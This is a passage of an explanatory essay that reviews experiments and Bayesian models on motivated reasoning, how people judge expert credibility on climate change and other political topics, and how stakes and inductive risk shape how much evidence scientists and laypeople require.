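In 2011 the three researchers tested whether such loyalties affect whom people regard as an expert. Nicholson's *We Only Trust Experts If They Agree with Us* describes the part of the study about climate change. Participants read about a fictional scientist who always had the same credentials but either accepted climate change or was skeptical of it. When he accepted it, participants who thought that economic activity could not harm the environment were 70% less likely than others to agree that he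 was an expert. When he was skeptical, the others were 50% less likely than that group to agree. Both figures are apparently differences in percentage points. The researchers found similar results for nuclear waste and gun control.

Differences this large would change what people think the experts believe. Suppose 90 of 100 scientists see a danger and 10 don't, and people recognize 90% of the scientists who agree with them as experts but only 20% of the others. Someone who wants to hear that there is no danger will count 18 experts who see one and 9 who don't, and conclude that only two-thirds of experts see a danger. Someone on the other side will count 81 and 2, and conclude that 98% do. Both could follow Anderson's advice to accept the consensus and still disagree about how strong it is.

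The experiment is good evidence that people don't trust an expert on a divisive subject because of credentials alone. It is weaker evidence that loyalty is the reason, because someone already sure the climate is warming has some grounds to doubt the competence of a scientist who denies it.

In *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, Washburn and Skitka (2017) asked whether conservatives are more prone to this bias than liberals. Each of their 1,169 American participants read about an invented study of either a skin cream or one of six political issues, such as gun control or immigration. The results were shown in a misleading table like the one about chocolate milk. Participants were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct reading suited their views (odds ratio 1.71). Since about half of them read it correctly overall, that ratio corresponds to roughly 55% compared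 with 41%.

The researchers then explained the correct reading and asked participants how far they agreed with it and trusted it, on a scale from 1 to 6. Conservatives were 0.42 points more dismissive when the result favored a liberal policy than when it favored a conservative one. Liberals were 0.30 points more dismissive in the opposite case. The difference between the two sides was not reliable. People were not found to be more dismissive of unwelcome results about nuclear power or health care, perhaps because they cared less about nuclear power and were less sure of their answers on health care.

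Some of this distrust may have had little to do with politics. More people misread the table when its message was unwelcome, and those who misread it were much more dismissive of the correct reading, perhaps because they disliked learning that they were wrong. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome tables was also not clearly smaller for the skin cream, about which few people have strong feelings, though the groups for each issue were too small to rule out a difference.

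These results also don't show that liberals and conservatives reject real science equally often. That depends on which findings are inconvenient for each side, and climate change is a large and persistent one for conservatives. Kahan adds in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that scientists, too, sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion.

### When a stake does not bias people

A personal stake can make people weigh arguments more carefully. In experiments by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard arguments for policies they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them remembered more of the arguments than those who didn't. They were less persuaded by weak arguments, as we would expect if they were looking for reasons to say no, but more persuaded by strong ones, even though the policy would cost them money.

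Kunda replies that these students could have been both careful and biased. They might have found the strong arguments even more convincing if they had liked the conclusion. Testing this would require giving the same message to people with opposite wishes, as she did with caffeine. Her reply is fair, but people who stood to lose by a conclusion still moved toward it when the arguments were good.

The most serious contrary evidence comes from a much larger experiment. People who drive big cars or fly often might feel better about their habits if they doubted that humans are changing the climate. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tried to create a similar motive for doubt among 4,000 American adults. Participants in the main groups could either keep $20 or have it go to an organization that fights climate change. Those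 in the comparison groups could only divide the $20 between two such organizations, so they had no selfish choice to excuse.

Some participants then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. Others chose between two short videos, one that followed the science and one that played down climate change. If people deny climate change to excuse selfish choices, those who could keep the $20 should have guessed that more scientists were doubtful and chosen the slanted video more often.

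| | Could keep the $20 | Could not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess at the number of doubtful scientists | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Share who chose the slanted video | 49.7% | 51.5% |

Both differences were small enough to be chance, and both were the opposite of what was predicted. A fifth group learned about the videos before deciding what to do with the money. If people look for excuses in advance, more of this group should have kept the money, but only slightly more did (44%, compared with 41% of those who did not yet know about the videos).

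The sample was large enough that the data are hard to reconcile with an average rise of more than about 0.8 in the number of scientists whom participants thought doubtful. Only about 41% of participants took the money, so even if only they distorted their guesses, they can't have raised them by much more than 2 on average.

The assumption that everyone else was unaffected may be wrong. Participants who gave up the $20 may have felt more committed to the cause and so guessed lower, which could have hidden a rise in the guesses of those who kept it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some sign of this in the lower half of the guesses, though they had not planned that analysis.

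Participants also had little to gain by keeping the money. The computer picked one in ten for payment, and in the groups that guessed about scientists it paid out on either the guess or the donation, so keeping the $20 was worth about a dollar on average. An oil worker whose job depends on climate policy has a far stronger motive to doubt the science. Participants who kept the money may not have needed to deny anything, because they could tell themselves that $20 makes no difference or that they needed it more.

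Stoetzer and Zimmermann offer two explanations. Motivated reasoning may matter little for beliefs about climate change, in which case giving people accurate information should help. Or people may deny climate change to fit in with their political group, a motive that the $20 did not affect. IZA, the labor economics institute in Bonn where Stoetzer works, reports that the results give some indication of this.

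That evidence is weak. Democrats who could keep the money guessed about 4.5 higher than other Democrats, and Republicans who could keep it guessed about 3.3 lower than other Republicans, but each difference could be due to chance. Republicans guessed 13 higher than Democrats in the comparison group, and 60% of them chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats. But the parties also differ in where they get their news, so the gap doesn't show that anyone is protecting an identity.

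### How well the results have held up

The finding that people doubt threatening health claims has the best replication record. Kunda found it again in her second caffeine study. Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken reported a similar result in 1992, after matching coffee drinkers with other people who had started with the same beliefs about the danger. In several experiments, Ditto's group found that people were more skeptical of unwelcome diagnoses, though most of that evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Dawson and colleagues repeated their card experiment in a different form, which is helpful, but less so than a test by an independent team.

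Washburn and Skitka designed their study partly to extend a 2013 experiment on numeracy by Kahan and others, and they found the same general tendency for people to read tables as supporting conclusions they welcomed. Independent teams do not appear to have repeated Campbell and Kay's climate experiment in its original form. Because new findings in social science often fail to replicate, the 47-point gap warrants the most caution.

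Stoetzer and Zimmermann's experiment does not directly contradict the older ones, because nobody had tried its design before. Its advantage over most of them is that the journal agreed to publish it before the researchers collected the data, so publication did not depend on the result.

### Money or group identity?

Money has the weakest support of the motives these experiments tested. A small sum had no detectable effect on what people believed about climate scientists, and the students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment were open to good arguments for a policy that would cost them far more. There is better evidence that people doubt findings that threaten their health. On public controversies, political commitments predict whom people trust and how they read evidence much better than money does.

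It is less certain whether those commitments work through group identity. These experiments changed the message but not anyone's group, and they compared people who already differed in their values, their friends and what they had read. Kahan's results would look much the same if participants were defending personal principles, as Campbell believes, or judging a scientist by what they already thought was true. It is therefore reasonable to say that politics matters more than money in disputes like the one over climate change, but not yet that people doubt climate scientists mainly to fit in.

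The bias against unwelcome findings seems fairly small when researchers use large samples and present one finding at a time. In Washburn and Skitka's study, whether a result suited people's views accounted for about 2% of the variation in how much they dismissed it. Kahan found much larger gaps, but he compared people with opposed values, so the gaps also reflect any other differences between those people.

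A small bias against unwelcome findings can add up over many studies. Suppose two people start with 50% credence in a claim and read ten independent studies for it and ten against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The evidence is balanced, so both should stay at 50%. But if each treats the studies they dislike as having a ratio of only 1.7, the person who likes the claim will end up at 84% and the person who dislikes it at 16%.

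But if 15 of the 20 studies support the claim, the reader who dislikes it will still become 99% confident that it's true. So a bias of this size could keep people disagreeing about an open question, but it can't explain why someone would reject a finding as well supported as human-caused warming. People who reject that finding have probably seen different evidence, or they discount what climate scientists say much more heavily than this reader does.

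## How can self-serving doubt be told apart from doubt that follows from honest prior beliefs?

People may doubt what a scientist says because they dislike it, or because it conflicts with what they already had reason to believe. Even an unbiased listener should trust a source less after hearing it make a surprising claim, because unreliable sources make such claims more often than reliable ones do. Two unbiased listeners with different beliefs will therefore end up trusting different sources. To an observer, they can look just like two people who each believe what suits them.

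### How an unbiased listener comes to distrust a source

Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. A source neither of them knows then says the claim is true. Both had thought the source was equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin flip.

A source that flipped a coin would affirm the claim half the time. Ann would expect a reliable source to affirm it 82% of the time, with 81% coming from cases where the claim is true and the source is right, and 1% from cases where the claim is false and the source is wrong. The affirmation therefore favors reliability by 82 to 50, and her trust in the source rises to 82/132, or 62%. Ben would expect a reliable source to affirm the claim only 18% of the time, so his trust falls to 18/68, or 26%.

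| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the claim before | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a reliable source would affirm it | 82% | 18% |
| Chance that a coin-flipper would affirm it | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the source, starting from 50% | 62% | 26% |
| Credence in the claim after | 95% | 21% |

Ben now trusts the source less but believes its claim more, because a source that may be flipping coins is still somewhat more likely to affirm a true claim than a false one. Ann and Ben's disagreement about the source also affects how they judge its claims on other subjects. If it affirms a second, unrelated claim that both think 50% likely, Ann should become 75% confident of it and Ben only 61%.

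People say they judge claims against their prior beliefs in everyday life. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 38 Australians to collect examples of political misinformation during the 2025 federal election and explain their choices. The most common reason, given for 28% of the 254 examples, was that the claim contradicted what the person already knew. Perceived bias came next, at 22%. An independent fact checker found that 37% of the examples were true and only 10% were false. Checking claims against prior beliefs can evidently lead people to mistake true claims for misinformation, whether or not they have a motive to reject them.

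But if five independent sources of this kind all affirmed the claim, Ben should become 88% confident of it. He could remain doubtful if he suspected that they all shared a fault. For example, if he thought there was a 50% chance that everyone in the field says "yes" whatever the evidence shows, five affirmations would raise his confidence only from 10% to 15%. An honest person who rejects a well-supported consensus must therefore either have thought the claim very unlikely to begin with or have a low opinion of the whole field, and other people can ask for the basis of that opinion of the field.

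### What the classic experiments could not separate

In the 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found fault with the study that contradicted their view and ended up with more extreme views. We would expect Ann and Ben to criticize studies unevenly too, disagreeing about whether a study was any good as soon as they heard its result.

It is harder to explain why both sides became more extreme. Two studies with opposite results would leave both Ann and Ben exactly where they started.

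Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, work out what partial trust does in general. Their unbiased reasoner has two theories about a piece of evidence, one in which the source is as described and one in which it isn't, and averages them:

chance of the evidence = trust × chance if the source is as described + (1 − trust) × chance if it is not

The reasoner calculates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The ratio of these probabilities determines how much the reasoner should change their belief. In Ann and Ben's case, the second theory was the coin flip. Noor and Yang prove that mixed evidence can push people with opposite beliefs further apart only if they also have different second theories.

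People on opposite sides may well have different theories of this kind. Suppose supporters of the death penalty think that half the researchers are activists who always report no deterrence, while opponents think that half are hard-liners who always report deterrence. A supporter will treat a finding of deterrence as strong evidence, because no activist would report it, and a finding of no deterrence as weak evidence. After reading both studies, a supporter who started at 90% will be at 98%, and an opponent who started at 10% will be at 2%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but if they decided that all the dishonest researchers were on the other side because they wanted to think so, their motive has shaped that earlier belief rather than their reading of the studies.

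Partial trust in a source can also make people react less to a startling result than to an ordinary one whose stated evidence is equally strong. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. Suppose 9% of acquaintances in trouble would send such an email, and 1% of the rest. If the email is known to be genuine, it is nine times as likely to come when the acquaintance is in trouble as when they are not. But if there is a 10% chance that someone has hacked the account, and hackers always ask for money, it is only about 1.7 times as likely. If one acquaintance in ten is in trouble, receiving the email raises the chance of a hack from 10% to 86%. Similarly, someone who reads about an astonishing experimental effect can suspect an error without disliking the conclusion.

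### The same problem in research on climate change

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most evidence for motivated reasoning about the climate is equally consistent with people trying to reach the truth, a problem they call observational equivalence. A skeptic who rejects a scientific report may want to stay a skeptic, or may want the truth but have little faith in the scientists. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded most groups but not well-informed Republicans, who may have been better at defending their views or may have heard more reasons to distrust climate scientists.

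People who move away from a message may still be trying to be accurate. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages calling for government action on the climate, each from a former congressman. None increased support, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath point out that listeners who think a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposite interests can reasonably do the reverse of what the speaker advises. That explanation works better for policy advice than for statements of fact, because people seldom have grounds to treat a factual statement as evidence of its opposite.

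Tone may matter too. New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that gave each participant counterarguments tailored to that person's beliefs. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made them more extreme. The vitriol could have made people defensive, but they could also have reasonably taken it as evidence that the writer didn't care about getting things right.

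Druckman and McGrath may even understate the problem. They treat it as a sign of a motive when people judge evidence to be weaker the further it is from their existing beliefs, but Ben did this without a motive. Their point about the practical difference is more convincing. A person with honest doubts should respond to a source that meets their standards, whereas a person protecting a conclusion will probably find fault with that source too.

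They also warn that unbiased reasoning may not lead people to the scientists' view. In a study they cite, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made liberals and conservatives alike less likely to believe that scientists agree. The viewers updated on what they saw, as unbiased people do, but the video was wrong.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) traces the difficulty to two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods but switch the result, so that it suits some readers and not others. In the other, they attribute the same information to different political parties. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because switching the result changes both how welcome it is and how plausible it seems, and switching the party changes how credible the source seems. Kahan's experiment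 with the fictional climate scientist used the first design, as did Washburn and Skitka's with the misleading tables. Kunda's caffeine study is less open to this criticism, because it had a comparison group of men, who drank coffee but were not at risk.

### How honest distrust can divide a community

Small differences in trust can become permanent when people learn from one another. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) begins with a medical dispute about whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Most physicians think it can't, and point to randomized trials in which long courses did not help. A minority who treat patients for "chronic Lyme" point to studies in which monkeys still tested positive after intense treatment. The majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry interests have swayed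 the majority. Yet nearly all of them seem to want to help patients, and they can read the same papers.

O'Connor and Weatherall built a model to show how this could happen without bad faith. In the model, doctors choose between two treatments. They know treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but as far as the doctors know, it could be slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better and shares the results honestly, but gives less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own.

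Doctors who favor A never try B, so they can learn about it only from the colleagues they trust least. If the two camps' beliefs grow far enough apart, the A camp stops learning about B. The community can then stay split indefinitely, usually with less accurate beliefs than it would otherwise have had. Suppose B cures either 60% or 40% of patients, and a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that it cures 60%. A single report of 60 cures in 100 patients would raise that doctor's confidence to over 99% if they trusted it fully, but leave it at 10% if they ignored the report.

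The doctors in the model don't care which treatment proves better. They discount a report because of who sent it, whatever its results. O'Connor and Weatherall consider this easier to justify than discounting unwelcome results, but they don't call it rational. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds that the split appears regardless of how the scientists are connected. It also describes its own related simulations as "how-possibly" results. The same caution applies here, because the model shows only that honest researchers could become divided this way, not that Lyme researchers did.

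Unbiased people who see the same evidence can still move in opposite directions. Economists have proved that a version of this cannot happen with beliefs about a single question, but *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that it can when people have beliefs about several questions at once. Suppose one person thinks there is a 62.5% chance that the liberal policy is best on the economy, and the same for immigration. Another person gives the conservative policies those odds. Both then learn that the same side is right on both questions, but not which side. The first person should become 75% confident in the liberal policy on each question, and the second 75% confident in the conservative one.

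Whether a claim is true and whether the researchers are honest are also linked questions, which is how readers of the death-penalty studies could honestly come to disagree more. But Danenberg shows that such a disagreement can survive unlimited evidence only if some false possibility fits all the evidence as well as the truth does. This is plausible for a dispute about the best immigration policy, but much less so for whether a drug protects babies from HIV, because people who start out on opposite sides can run a trial.

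### Is it fair to look harder at one side?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can be rational even when they can predict which way their beliefs will drift. Part of his argument is that a reader who finds a serious flaw in a study knows it is there, while a reader who finds none cannot tell whether the study is sound or the flaw is well hidden. Readers therefore learn the most from searching when there is a flaw to find, so those with limited time have reason to search where flaws seem likely.

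A study seems more likely to be flawed when it contradicts what one has good reason to believe. After the source affirmed the claim, Ben thought there was a 74% chance that the source was a coin-flipper, and Ann thought there was a 38% chance. If a careful search exposes a coin-flipper 60% of the time, Ben can expect a 44% chance of exposing one, and Ann 23%. Ben therefore has more reason than Ann to spend an evening checking, even if he has no wish for the claim to be false.

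This is a good defense of uneven scrutiny but a weaker defense of the beliefs people usually form afterward. A reader who has checked ten unwelcome studies and no welcome ones knows about flaws on only one side. If four of the ten were flawed, the reader should suspect that some of the welcome studies are flawed too. People who forget how selectively they searched will drift toward what they already thought, like the patients who repeated a medical test only after bad news.

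### A message that should teach nobody anything

To isolate a motive, an experimenter needs a message that an unbiased person would have no reason to trust or distrust. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) achieved this by making every message about a claim that the participant receiving it considered 50% likely. An unbiased person with that belief would expect a reliable source and one that answers at random to each affirm the claim half the time, so hearing it affirmed would not change their trust in the source.

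He began by asking Americans factual questions with numerical answers. He told them, for example, that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. The computer then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. This message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to judge how likely it was to have come from True News. Accurate answers improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

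Someone who thinks the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower than their estimate should expect a reliable source and an unreliable one to each say "higher" half the time, so the message gives no clue about which source sent it. A Republican who starts with that belief but likes the idea that crime rose under Obama may still trust "higher" more than "lower".

Thaler analyzed 987 participants who passed attention checks, and tested for political motives in the 897 who preferred one party. On average, they thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically clear for eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change and gun laws, and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of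 the United States, fell in between. A preregistered replication a year later found the same pattern.

Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. This follows if the same motives had already distorted their guesses. A Republican whose guess about the murder rate was too high would welcome a false message that the rate was even higher.

The design's main weakness is that it depends on people giving their true median. If participants actually thought there was a 54.5% chance the answer was on their party's side of their guess, honest reasoning would produce the whole 9-point gap. Thaler checked for skewed beliefs and misreported medians and found they were unlikely to explain the results. The neutral topics also make confusion about the task an unlikely explanation.

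The 9-point gap is real but moderate. Ann and Ben's trust in the source differed by 36 points without any motive, though only because their starting beliefs were so far apart. Thaler's participants also knew only that one of the two sources was always right and the other always wrong. Real experts have employers and reputations, and knowing about these could either limit wishful thinking or provide more excuses for it.

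### How motives affect beliefs about sources

Later experiments suggest that people also judge a source by whether its message flatters them. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes work by Avtar and Ballyk (2026) in which participants received a message about themselves from one of two sources. Asked whether it came from the more informative source, they tended to favor the answer that was better for their ego, especially when interpreting the message depended more on knowing its source.

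Motives may also affect whether people treat agreeing sources as independent. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants messages about their performance on an IQ test and asked whether identical messages came from the same source, in which case the second added no information. Participants generally underestimated how strongly identical messages pointed to a single source, and did so more when the messages were flattering. This difference disappeared when the messages weren't about them. Someone judging a scientific dispute might similarly treat experts they agree with as independent and dismiss the others as repeating one another. But Qiao reports that a later version of the study found no significant effect on what participants believed about their own scores.

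Qiao's own experiment suggests that motives mostly affect people who settle on a single explanation. A computer chose one of two urns and drew a colored ball from it. Participants judged which urn it had chosen, but what the color indicated depended on which of two equally likely setups the computer was using. In some rounds, participants would earn more if the computer had chosen urn X.

The extra money raised participants' belief in urn X by 1.7 percentage points on average. More than 60% of participants gave weight to both setups, as Ann and Ben did with their two theories of the source, and the money raised their belief by only 0.5 points. About 17% picked whichever setup fitted the ball best and ignored the other, and the money raised their belief by 8.4 points. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people who have decided that scientists are either honest or corrupt should be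 more open to self-serving doubt than people who allow for both possibilities. The evidence for this is thin, because the size of the two groups depends on the statistical method. In another version of the analysis, about a third of participants picked a single setup.

Party loyalty is harder to isolate than money, because Democrats and Republicans differ in what they have read as well as in what they want. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, tried to separate the two by assigning people to groups, so that nobody arrived with years of one-sided information. ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation* reports that the 1,400 American participants were still more likely to accept information that suited their assigned group.

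Unlike the older experiments, this one shows that belonging to a group can bias people even when they have learned nothing from the group. It doesn't show how much real disagreement between parties comes from this bias. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by accepting a pleasant statement about a new group, while real partisans have stronger loyalties and different information.

### Does skill reduce the bias?

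Better reasoning should help people who reject findings because they misunderstand them, but it might only give better excuses to people who are protecting a conclusion. Kahan and colleagues reported the second result in their 2013 experiment on what they called motivated numeracy. People who were good with numbers read a table about a skin cream more accurately than others did. When the same numbers were about gun control, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most divided.

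There may be an innocent explanation here too. A numerate person may glance at a table and stop if the result looks believable, but do the full calculation if it looks wrong. Numerical skill would then be most useful for rejecting surprising conclusions, as Dorst's argument suggests, even among people who only wanted the right answer.

The finding has also not held up well. Persson and colleagues found much weaker support for it in a 2021 preregistered replication. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans.

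In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres suspected that researchers had generalized from a few unusual topics. They asked two samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans about 17 issues that the public considers politically divisive, including vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified food and global warming. If good reasoners use their skill to defend their party's position, they should be closer to the scientific view than weaker reasoners in one party and further from it in the other.

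This happened on none of the 17 issues in the first sample and on three in the second: global warming, evolution and the big bang. For global warming, the correlation between reasoning skill and the scientific view was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans. For vaccines, it was 0.46 and 0.48, respectively. Across both parties and both samples, better reasoners were closer to the scientific view in 40 of 68 comparisons and further from it in only 6.

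Basic knowledge of science predicted people's views more consistently than politics did. Across all 17 issues, its correlation with acceptance of science was about 0.36, compared with about −0.15 for conservatism. This comparison understates how well politics predicted views, because conservatives were expected to be closer to the science on some issues, so political effects partly canceled out. On the four issues where liberals were closer, politics was the stronger predictor. Nearly half the second sample also failed an attention check, and Pennycook and colleagues kept them in the analysis.

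A newer European study is less encouraging about education. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a 16-question quiz, mostly on immigration, inequality, climate change and controversial science such as 5G and water fluoridation. On each topic, half the correct answers suited one side and half suited the other. People were 18 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer fitted their views.

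People with higher IQ scores or more education did better on both welcome and unwelcome answers, but overall the gap between the two was not clearly smaller for them. Each step on a five-step education scale narrowed the gap by about 4.5 points for immigration but widened it by about 4.1 points for science. Cefala and colleagues suggest that educated people's views about science are more closely tied to their identity.

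The 18 points do not measure motive alone. Someone who honestly believes that immigration is very high will get the questions that confirm this belief right and the others wrong, even without wanting it to be true. Cefala and colleagues acknowledge that preferences and prior beliefs have the same effect in their model and don't try to say which matters more.

Their second round came closer to separating the two. For each question, participants saw a report that they knew was right 75% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed only 31% of the answers the report contradicted, and were 3.6 percentage points less likely to change one that fitted their views. Even this small difference could reflect honest doubt, because people may have been surer of those answers to begin with. Stubbornness in general hurt participants far more than political bias did.

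### Can a motivated belief be justified if it is true?

Self-serving reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. In *Skepticism Motivated*, Carter and McKenna imagine a student, Tim, who uncritically believes whatever the people around him approve of. His family talks about climate science often and accurately, so Tim believes, correctly, that humans are warming the planet. A second student, Tim*, has the same habit, but his family mentions climate change only to dismiss it, so he denies it.

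Tim*'s belief is plainly unjustified. Carter and McKenna argue that Tim's is too, and that he does not *know* humans are warming the planet. Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief *because* of those reasons. A juror may hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty but vote to convict because he dislikes the man's face. The verdict is right and the evidence supports it, but the evidence isn't why the juror convicted. Similarly, Tim has heard good arguments about the climate, but he accepts them because they are socially approved.

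One objection is that Tim is only deferring to authorities, as laypeople must. Carter and McKenna agree that such deference can be reasonable, but say it depends on why a person defers. Someone who follows climate scientists because they are likely to be right has a reason connected to the truth, while someone who would follow anybody their friends admired does not.

This answer is right about Tim, but we can't apply it to everyone whose upbringing influenced their beliefs. Hardwig's layperson would also have believed different things in a different family. The important difference is whether a person's trust would change if they learned that the source was unreliable. A child who trusts doctors because her parents do, but would stop if the doctors' treatments kept failing, is in a better position than Tim.

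By the same standard, a person can be wrong without being self-serving. Ben started out thinking the claim was unlikely, and if he had good reasons for that, his distrust of the source was justified even if the claim was true. But Tim's habit will eventually give him false beliefs. Carter and McKenna cite a survey by Kahan and colleagues in which 37% of people on the political right, but only 20% on the left, thought that most scientists agree nuclear waste can be buried safely. The US National Academy of Sciences has reported that scientists do agree on this. If Tim's family is typical of the left, he will be wrong about nuclear waste because of the same habit that made him right about the climate.

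## Can high stakes justify demanding more proof from experts?

Ben distrusted his source because he thought its claim was improbable. People can also agree with an expert about how probable a harm is and still refuse the expert's advice, because they would suffer more from a mistake than the expert would. A personal stake can therefore change how probable a claim seems, which is a bias, or how probable it has to be before someone acts on it, which may be sensible. An observer would see both as a demand for more proof.

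### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a treatment brings a benefit *b* if it is safe and a cost *c* if it is harmful, each compared with going without it. If *p* is the chance that it is harmful, a person should accept it when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

(1 − p) × b > p × c, which is the same as p < b ÷ (b + c)

Someone who thinks a treatment's possible harm would be nine times as large as its benefit should accept it only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If the harm would be ninety-nine times as large, the limit is 1%. Two people who both put the chance at 5% can therefore choose differently without disagreeing about the science.

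The limit also determines how much expert testimony each person needs. Suppose both initially think there is a 20% chance that the treatment is harmful, and that independent experts call 90% of safe treatments safe but also mistakenly call 10% of harmful ones safe.

| | Chance of harm | Limit of 10% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking anyone | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |
| After one expert says "safe" | 2.7% | Accept | Refuse |
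| After two experts say "safe" | 0.3% | Accept | Accept |

The person with more to lose has good reason to ask for a second opinion, and good reason to stop asking once it arrives.

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to include the patient's own values. One of its examples is anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots but makes 4% of patients bleed. For a patient with a 10% risk of another clot, it cuts that risk by 8 percentage points. A patient who thinks a clot and a bleed equally bad should take the drug, but one who thinks a bleed three times as bad should not, because 4 × 3 is more than 8.

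### The risks of refusing

Refusing a treatment can also be a mistake, and the harm from that mistake should be included in the same calculation. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* illustrates this by assigning a level of harm to each of four outcomes.

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor intervenes | 15 | 5 |
| Doctor does not intervene | 95 | 0 |

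If a patient has a 10% chance of having the disease, intervening has an expected harm of 6 and doing nothing has an expected harm of 9.5. On these figures, the doctor should intervene whenever the chance of disease is above about 6%. But someone who thinks only about what the intervention might do will compare 6 with zero rather than 9.5, and will refuse however likely the disease is, because every intervention has some expected harm.

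People easily overlook the harm that can come from not vaccinating, since a vaccine injury follows something the parents did, while a disease seems to come from outside. As a matter of values, parents may still give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent, but they can't reasonably give the latter no weight at all.

### How scientists decide that the evidence is enough

Scientists must also decide how much proof to require before their findings reach the public. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers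 call this the argument from inductive risk.

Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as the level of statistical significance. A study that allows a false alarm for 5% of harmless chemicals might miss a real harm 36% of the time. If it allowed false alarms for only 1%, it would miss that harm about 63% of the time. A larger study would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats.

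Her most telling example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Other experts later reread the slides, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and each reading gave different counts. The seven pathologists in the last group disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. They could not be kept entirely unaware of which rats had received more dioxin, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Classifying doubtful growths as cancer protects the public at the industry's expense, and classifying them as harmless does the reverse.

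The researchers also had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats given the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumors, but each group contained only 50 rats. If that dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, about 60% of such experiments would have no extra cases. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

Douglas thinks values may play what she calls an indirect role in science, by helping to set how much evidence is enough, but not a direct one, by standing in for evidence. She ends by noting that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument.

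### Should scientists leave values to the public?

Defenders of value-free science reply that scientists should report how probable a claim is and let others decide whether that is enough. Douglas discusses two philosophers, Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who thought that weighing the consequences of error was not the scientist's job. This ideal is attractive for someone with unusual stakes. A patient who learns that a drug has a 3% chance of being harmful can decide whether that risk is acceptable, rather than having to accept someone else's judgment that the drug is "safe".

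Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis good enough. This reply is weak on its own, because the scientist could report a range, and an error of one percentage point usually does less harm than a wrong verdict of "safe". Douglas's better answer is that pathologists have already sorted the doubtful slides by the time anyone calculates a probability, and a regulator who sees only the total can't undo their choices.

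But the pathologists could report clear and doubtful tumors separately. *Inductive Risk* lists a similar criticism, that scientists can qualify the hypotheses they accept. If a laboratory reports twelve clear tumors and six doubtful ones, a cautious reader can count eighteen and a less cautious one twelve. If it reports only a total of eighteen, a regulator may also add a second safety margin without knowing about the first. Scientists make too many choices in a study to report them all this way, but they can report the few that would change the answer. Value-free science is therefore a useful aim even if nobody can fully achieve it.

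### Trusting the experts' standards

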